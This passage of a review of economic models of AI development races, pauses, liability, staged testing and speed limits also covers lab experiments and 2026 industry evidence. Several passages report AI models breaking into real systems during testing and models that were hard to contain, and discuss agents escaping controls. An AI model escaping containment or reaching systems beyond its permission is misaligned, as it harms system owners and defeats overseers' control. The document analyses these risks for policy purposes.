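This period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under the unlimited common rule. When only one company restrains itself, it achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company. More safety work helps less than one might expect because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Gan concludes that the accord's audits may reduce the risk but will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up.

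Gan's assumption that racing carries a 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk were 25% instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4%. The unlimited rule is also close to a halt, because companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable.

Gan finds one other way to reach the cooperative pace, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. In practice, companies would publish more slowly and less completely, and foreign rivals would also benefit. Embedded evaluators could instead tell rivals how far a company has advanced without passing on its methods.

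The claim that voluntary restraint cannot last follows largely from the assumption that each company chooses only once. Gan's companies cannot respond when a rival speeds up, so they are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma shown in the first table. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond, so they can pace without a binding rule. The accord could help real companies do the same if its auditors told each signatory when another had sped up. The accord does not require the auditors to publish their findings, but the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and could share the findings at those meetings.

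## Does delay teach anything, and should the law impose it?

A law that slowed AI companies equally would ease the fear of falling behind among the companies it covered. It would also postpone the benefits of the technology, so lawmakers need a reason to think the delay would be worthwhile. The usual reason is that society would learn more about the danger, but that depends on where the evidence comes from. In *Breakdowns*, p changes only when somebody works on the risky project, so nobody learns anything if everyone pauses. But people may also learn from laboratory tests, research on older systems, or evidence that turns up as time passes.

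### What a pause is worth

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) compares these two kinds of learning in a two-period model. Suppose a new technology earns society $1 billion a period if it is harmless and costs it $3 billion a period if it is dangerous. The probability of danger, p, is 0.3, and the two periods count equally. The expected loss is $0.2 billion a period, so a society that could learn nothing would reject the technology.

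If people can learn only by using the technology, releasing it to everyone shows within one period whether it is dangerous. The expected loss in the first period is $0.2 billion, but there is a 70% chance of earning $1 billion in the second, so the expected total gain is $0.5 billion. A pause leaves p at 0.3, so the technology looks as unattractive afterwards as before.

Now suppose that use teaches nothing, but that laboratory tests during the first period would catch 80% of dangerous technologies. If society pauses and the tests find nothing, it goes ahead. It has a 70% chance of earning $1 billion and a 6% chance of losing $3 billion, which is worth $0.52 billion. The options compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

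| | People learn only from use | People learn only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Release now, withdrawal impossible | -0.40 | -0.40 |
| Pause for one period | 0 | 0.52 |

Even in the last column, information is a reason to pause only if withdrawal is impossible. If society can withdraw the technology, it gets the test results in time to use them whether or not it pauses, so the only benefit of pausing is to avoid any expected loss in the first period. At p = 0.2, the first period has an expected gain, so releasing at once is worth more ($0.88 billion) than pausing ($0.68 billion). If withdrawal is impossible, releasing at once is worth only $0.4 billion, and pausing is better.

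A limited release can help when people learn only from using a technology and can't undo its release. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of potential users who have the technology. With the payoffs above, society should release it to everyone if p is below 0.14, to two thirds of users at p = 0.2 and to 45% at p = 0.27. Above about 0.29, society should not release it at all. Without any learning, society would release it to everyone up to p = 0.25 and to nobody above that. The chance to learn therefore narrows the release when p is between 0.14 and 0.25, and justifies a partial release when p is between 0.25 and about 0.29.

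Gans doubts that laboratories can reveal harms that depend on how people adapt. A test might show that AI makes it harder to assess students, but not whether students would eventually learn more from it. Laboratories seem better suited to finding out whether an AI agent tries to escape its controls. But a company can test a new model only after building it, so a pause in releases leaves time for such tests, whereas a pause in development limits them to existing models. Testing can also be dangerous, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed.

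### Time for repairs

A pause also gives researchers time to make technologies safer. Suppose a period of safety work would make half of all dangerous technologies harmless, without revealing which ones. In the example, p would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and a technology that society would have rejected would be worth $0.4 billion in the second period.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of AI safety research removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator could promise both a low monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of at most 12 months. In Gan's scenario, safety research must halve the danger from the final model almost six times to meet the risk limit. With all of a company's computing power, this would take about 17 months, less than the 30 months the deadline allows for all development. If research were half as productive, it would take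 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

If research were about 70% as productive as the scenario assumes, a company could keep both promises by doing safety research first and then developing at the usual pace. The chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These figures depend on the scenario's starting assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar scenario, which assumes that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

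### Why adoption might start slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for delay in an economy where people learn by waiting. Each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals its harmful uses. Society survives, but each sector that has switched is unable to switch back with probability η. The damage in those sectors grows with the technology's power.

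The belief p falls as time passes without a disaster, but equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

As before, r is the discount rate and λ the hazard rate of a dangerous technology. Let o and n be the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and let z be the old technology's output as a fraction of the new one's. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once the damage it could suffer, as a multiple of the new technology's output, is less than

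1 + (r - n)·((1 - z)/(pλη) - z/(r - o)).

The sectors that would do the least damage therefore adopt first. When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the damage that society should be willing to risk, so adoption accelerates as years pass without a disaster and p falls.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, p starts at 0.2, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Private firms bear only part of it: where the damage is four times output, for instance, the firm bears twice its output. The formula gives these shares of sectors using the new technology if no disaster has occurred:

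| Years | Growth of 2.6% a year: best for society | Growth of 2.6% a year: firms' choice | Growth of 3.8% a year: best for society | Growth of 3.8% a year: firms' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |

Firms adopt too fast because they ignore the harm to others. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then adopt early when they should adopt late. A uniform tax across sectors would delay adoption without changing this order, but a temporary ban in the most harmful sectors could change it.

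If a disaster's damage would exceed the technology's output, society should take longer to complete the switch when the technology improves faster. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging, and society loses less by waiting because most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The times in the table run to decades because the model assumes that a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. If it took two years, the best path at 2.6% growth would reach full adoption in about 12 years instead of 43. A more important assumption is that people can learn about the technology without using it. At 2.6% growth, no sector should switch for the first 18 years, during which p falls from 0.2 to 0.09. If people could learn only from use, p would still be 0.2 after those 18 years. Acemoglu and Lensman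 acknowledge that early use in a few sectors might then be worthwhile as an experiment.

Their model also covers only the use of a technology. The technology improves at a fixed rate no matter how few sectors adopt it, so the model leaves out a developer's decision about whether to slow down and any race between developers.

### Making companies pay

The law can slow companies without setting a date, by making them pay for the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a company without rivals should pay. For every dollar of profit that a safe system earns, customers gain a further C dollars beyond what they pay. An unsafe system does D dollars of harm, of which the company pays L. The expected gains from a single period of use are then

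company: (1 - p) - pL

society: (1 - p)(1 + C) - pD.

If L = D/(1 + C), society's gain is always 1 + C times the company's. The two then agree on whether to release the system at once, test it first or abandon it. The condition can also be written as

(D - L)/L = C/1,

which means that the ratio of external harm to private liability equals the ratio of external benefit to profit. A company that paid for all the harm would be too cautious, because it would count all of the harm but only part of the benefit.

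This works only if the company can pay. Suppose a safe system would earn the company $100 billion and give customers another $100 billion, while an unsafe one would do $10 trillion of harm. The right payment is then $5 trillion, and the company would release the system for a single period only if p was below 2%. If the company had only $500 billion to lose, it would release the system at any p up to 17%. A catastrophe might also leave no court to order the payment and nobody to receive it.

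Since each company would still want to go first, Choi and colleagues would combine the right payment with measures to reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity between AI systems. They also see a case for direct regulation if companies race because they fear missing out. In other work on harmful technologies, Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm occurs works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. This finding is most plausible when a company can afford to pay for the harm and a court can trace the harm to that company.

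### Testing first, then approval

Liability is also weaker when companies sincerely believe that their systems are safe. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion, and a dangerous system would do $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The regulator thinks the system is 30% likely to be dangerous, while the company thinks 3%. Even if it were liable for all the harm, the company would expect to pay $0.3 billion and would release the system, although the regulator expects $3 billion of harm.

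Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that a regulator could correct for this with a tax before release, but only if it knew what the company believed. The tax would have to be higher for more optimistic companies, so companies would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

They propose a two-stage rule instead. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise, it requires a test on a limited number of users and uses the results to decide whether the company may release the system or must withdraw it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, is an example, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

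A single tax rate can't set the right size for the test, because companies with different beliefs would respond to it differently. Suppose a test group has to be four times as large to double the chance of an informative result. The best group size then rises with the square of the ratio between the value of the information and the harm per user. A company that estimates this ratio at three times the regulator's estimate would want a group up to nine times as large. A cap on the number of users makes every company's group the same size, because even the most pessimistic company in the model wants to test on at least as many users as the regulator does.

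An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found that regulatory approval alone was not enough and that mandatory testing should be combined with liability. In the 2026 version, mandatory testing and approval are sufficient, even if companies can't pay for all the harm they do. Both versions rely on testing. Harm in the model is proportional to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. In a catastrophe, however, an AI system that escapes from a test with ten users might do as much damage as one with ten million, and there would be no second stage.

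The model also has only one company. With several, the regulator would have to decide whether a test result for one company's system applied to similar systems at other companies. Companies could again gain by letting a rival go first. A company whose system needed a test would also fall behind one whose system was approved immediately, so each would have a reason to present its system as low-risk.

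### A limit that moves with the evidence

The two-stage rule assumes that the company and the regulator see the same test results, but a company will often know more. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome, given that the company might learn things the regulator doesn't. In the basic version, the company pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop the technology up to a hard limit without further charges.

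The rule relies on the company being more willing than society to continue development. If bad news makes the company stop before the limit, society would have wanted it to stop too. Good news is a less reliable guide, because the company may continue when society would want it to stop. Suppose the company is willing to continue whenever p is below 0.5, while society would stop at 0.2. After each step without an accident, the company might estimate p at 0.45 and take another step. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that without a hard limit it can lead to unlimited losses. A tax that rises steadily with development does not prevent this. The regulator can raise the limit as it gathers its own evidence.

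*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to a company that learns both from developing the technology and from waiting. Development is irreversible, so going slowly keeps open the option of stopping at a lower level if bad news arrives. The regulator limits the technology's level at each date and adjusts later limits as it learns. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself with only its own information. Of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. Both results still hold, with a suitably adjusted limit, if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

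A speed limit can be lenient. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They leave open where a limit should be and who should set it.

Since the rule doesn't rely on the company paying for harm, it can work even when losses are larger than any company could pay for. But the regulator can adjust the limit in time only if warnings come before a catastrophe. If the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, protection depends entirely on the limit the regulator had already set.

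Rivals would weaken the guarantee in a different way. A lone company goes slower than the limit because it has learned something or expects to. But a company with a rival might see bad news and still go as fast as the limit allows, for fear of losing customers. The regulator could then no longer count on companies to act on what only they know, and would need either a lower limit or access to their evidence.

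## Do people and AI companies behave as the models predict?

The results so far assume that players calculate perfectly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists and psychologists have tested some of the predictions by paying people, mostly students, to play simplified versions of the games. These players decide within seconds or minutes and have little at stake, whereas AI companies have analysts, investors and months to think. The experiments therefore can't forecast what a company will do, but they can show where ordinary habits make people behave differently from a prediction.

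### Learning from other people's risks

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 students in Sydney play a version of the oil-exploration game by Keller and colleagues, in groups of two or three. At every moment, each player chose between a safe option that gave 10 points a second and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one gave 2,500 points at random times, averaging 25 points a second. In half of the groups, the risky option had the same quality for everyone, so players could learn from one another's results. In the control groups, the quality of each player's risky option was independent of the others', so players could learn nothing about their own option by watching one another.

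The theory predicts free-riding when the probability that the risky option is worthless is between about 66% and 77%. In that range, players who could learn from others chose the risky option 51% of the time, compared with 78% in the control groups. They also earned more than the control groups, by about 20% in pairs and 45% in threes, because they used what their partners had found out.

The theory doesn't explain some of this restraint. Players who could learn from others also held back early in the game, when under the theory each should have chosen the risky option whatever the others did. Pairs chose it 68% of the time in that early period, compared with 90% in the control groups. Hoelzemann and Klein find that this gap widened in the predicted range for pairs, but not detectably for groups of three.

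Players often took turns exploring. Before the first success, exactly one member of a pair was exploring 63% of the time, compared with 20% in the control groups. This looked more like the Markov equilibria than the better outcome that the threat Hörner and colleagues describe could sustain. Players showed no sign of encouragement, which is what the theory predicts when one success settles the question. But even players in the control groups chose the risky option at least 65% of the time after they should have given up.

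Other experiments have found an encouragement effect when players share the gains. Von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2018), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, report that their results confirm the main predictions of a two-person game in which one player's exploration makes it more worthwhile for the other to explore. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, studied which player goes first when one gives up less by trying the risky option. When only one player tried it in the first round, it was the player who gave up less, as predicted, at least 96% of the time. An AI company with little income from existing systems may be in that player's position.

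Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, paired 384 students in Amsterdam who each chose how much effort to put into a project that would pay both partners if it succeeded. In theory, players should put in less effort if their partner can see it, because visible effort without a success makes the partner pessimistic. The predicted effort was 10% of the maximum when visible and 34% when hidden. The students put in 71% when their effort was visible and 61% when it was hidden, although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.058).

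The students understood that visible failure would discourage their partner, but still worked harder when their effort was visible. Visibility had a similar effect when partners had separate projects and couldn't learn from each other, so Brütt suggests that the students were leading by example and setting a norm of high effort. This casts doubt on Bonatti and Hörner's prediction that companies searching for a breakthrough will slow down when they can see one another's work. But Brütt's partners shared the prize, and a company that sees a rival working hard on a product may feel threatened rather than inspired.

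All four experiments concern good news. They support the idea that people free-ride on information, but none tests whether people would do so when the information comes from damaging accidents.

### Avoiding a threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten that had to pay to avoid a catastrophe. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first made non-binding announcements of how many chips they meant to buy, then all chose once, at the same time.

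When players knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid a catastrophe, 18 of 20 groups bought enough. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, and 16 had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference.

The prices explain why the range matters. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/w. To the player who buys it, an expensive chip is worth

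0.05 + 15/w

euros. With a range of 100 chips this is €0.20, so a selfish player won't pay €1 for it, although it is worth €2 to the group. The player's own benefit covers the price only if w is below about 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges on either side of that dividing line, with 100 students for each:

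| Possible threshold | Groups that made certain of avoiding catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Past the dividing line, cooperation collapsed about as abruptly as the theory predicts, and promises lost much of their value.

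These groups of students were heading for catastrophe unless they paid to prevent it. In Diekert's reservoir, users start at a level they know is safe and lose nothing if everyone stays there. The students' position is closer to that of AI companies that would have to give up profitable work to stay safe. But companies, unlike the students, can respond to one another over months.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave players that chance. They had 240 people in Western Australia play in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group's total fell short. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected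 warning halfway through that narrowed the range:

| What the group knew | Average total contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Warning: $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Warning: $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. With only ten groups per condition, the difference between 70% and 30% is not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning reached the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player $22 over the whole game.

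For AI, this suggests that a smaller accident is more likely to get companies to cooperate if it shows where the serious danger begins. The break-ins of 2026 showed that testing could go wrong, but not how much more capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Companies also don't know how likely each possible threshold is, and *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty harmed coordination most when players lacked this information. Players coordinated better when there were early signals that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

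### Racing a stranger

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, come closest to the AI setting. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play technology companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

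Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this. The data also did not support their prediction that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would influence how safely they played.

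The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, players have a strong reason to take a small risk even if a reckless strategy would be disastrous.

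The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than a reaction to that move. In an analysis that allows for such differences, among players who had just played safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, and the effect was no longer quite significant. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

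The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds that the player would make an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was significant only in the analysis that took the player's first move into account. If the player had just made an unsafe move and the rival had not, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position, first moves and rivals' moves only after seeing that their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm these effects.

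A setback also hurt only the winner, so the experiment tests whether people match a rival's risks to win a prize, but not whether they would still do so if the rival's accident could ruin them too.

### Do AI companies share one danger, and do accidents reveal it?

The evidence about companies is harder to interpret, because researchers can't assign companies to treatments. It can still show whether companies meet the models' assumptions.

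In *Breakdowns*, a project is dangerous for every developer or for none. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit this reasonably well, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real systems during testing. In November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that both companies had more powerful unreleased models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. But the break-ins may have had different causes, since Anthropic blamed its own on a faulty test set-up that other companies may not have had.

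Suppose a developer starts at p = 0.5 and a rival's accident proves that the rival's project is dangerous. If ρ is the correlation between the two dangers, the developer's own p rises to 0.5 + 0.5ρ. In the running example, a lone developer stops when p is above 0.60, so it would continue after the rival's accident if ρ was below 0.2. If ρ was zero, developers would learn nothing from their rivals, and both free-riding and encouragement would disappear.

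*Racing to Ruin* depends on a different kind of common danger, in which one company's catastrophe ruins every company. No catastrophe has tested this assumption. A company that expected to survive a rival's catastrophe would have less reason to care whether the rival stopped.

Accidents also have to become known for quiet years to be strong evidence of safety. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, so its earlier silence was poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong. If only one in five accidents became known, two quiet years would lower p from 0.5 to 0.45, instead of the 0.27 in the first example. The prediction in *Breakdowns* that developers should grow bolder as quiet years pass would then be much weaker, and a company that assumed silence meant no accidents would start too soon.

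### Can rivals see one another's progress?

AI companies see only part of their rivals' progress, and sometimes they see it late. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A rival that relied on that report would have underestimated Anthropic's pace for about three months.

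A delay that short would seldom prevent pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but the firms in that example eventually see everything. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If rivals never learn enough to tell pacing from racing, the threat to race in response no longer deters racing, and pacing may fail without a binding rule.

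The redactions also point to a problem that the model leaves out. A company that proves it is going slowly may help its rivals go faster. An outside estimate like METR's reduces this problem if rivals trust the evaluator.

### Holding back a release without holding back development

According to Axios, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

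In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops no longer develops anything, but a company that keeps a model from customers can continue developing AI. METR's estimate shows how different the two can be. If AI is speeding up research, a model that no customer ever uses can still help build its successor. A rival that counted only public releases might think a company had slowed down when it had sped up.

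Withholding an AI system from release doesn't remove the danger either. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company can't cause an accident while it tests its system instead of releasing it. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal doesn't make it safe, and the break-ins during testing support this. If testing is dangerous too, the outcome in which both companies test first is less safe than the model implies. A law that requires approval only before release would come too late to prevent some accidents.

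### What can companies undo?

Since the training pauses of 2026 were temporary, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes them better than *Racing to Ruin* does. But a company can reverse only its speed. When it returns to cautious work, it still has the more capable model and the knowledge that went into it. If it has already advanced beyond what safety work can handle, it can only wait for safety work to catch up.

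A company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese models with downloadable weights. They warned that removing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

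This matters most for the models in which society learns by using the technology. In Gans's first example, releasing a technology at once was worthwhile only if society could withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule also depends on withdrawal after a failed test. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* can disappear if the danger from released models persists after every company stops development, as it did in the variant with a lasting hazard.

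### Reading motives from conduct

A free-riding company would hold back a model until a rival had released a similar one without an accident, and then release its own. The withholding of models in late 2026 could be the first step in this pattern, but it could equally reflect sincere caution, fear of lawsuits, high running costs, or a wish to keep the best research tool away from competitors. A cautious company would also restrict how its own staff used the model. Anthropic has a short restriction of this kind: it waits 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones.

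Evidence of encouragement is harder to find. Both companies paused training after accidents, as *Breakdowns* predicts when bad news raises p, but companies that only wanted to make repairs or protect their reputations would have done the same. OpenAI said it resumed training in October because it had improved its security, and did not mention any hope that rivals would follow and share what they learned. Anthropic soon responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures by publishing its own, which looked more like the leading by example in Brütt's experiment, but the companies were sharing measurements, not taking risks to produce information for one another.

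The release dates of autumn 2026 are consistent with preemption, but they alone can't show that any company released earlier than it would have without rivals. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new flagship models in November. Better chips and similar research methods could have made several models ready at about the same time. It would be stronger evidence of preemption if a company had cut short its planned safety tests after learning of a rival's launch date.

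Anthropic's redactions are clearer evidence that it thinks about its effect on rivals, because they made its account of its own progress harder for outsiders to check. But a company would have withheld the redacted material whether it wanted to protect its lead or slow the whole field.
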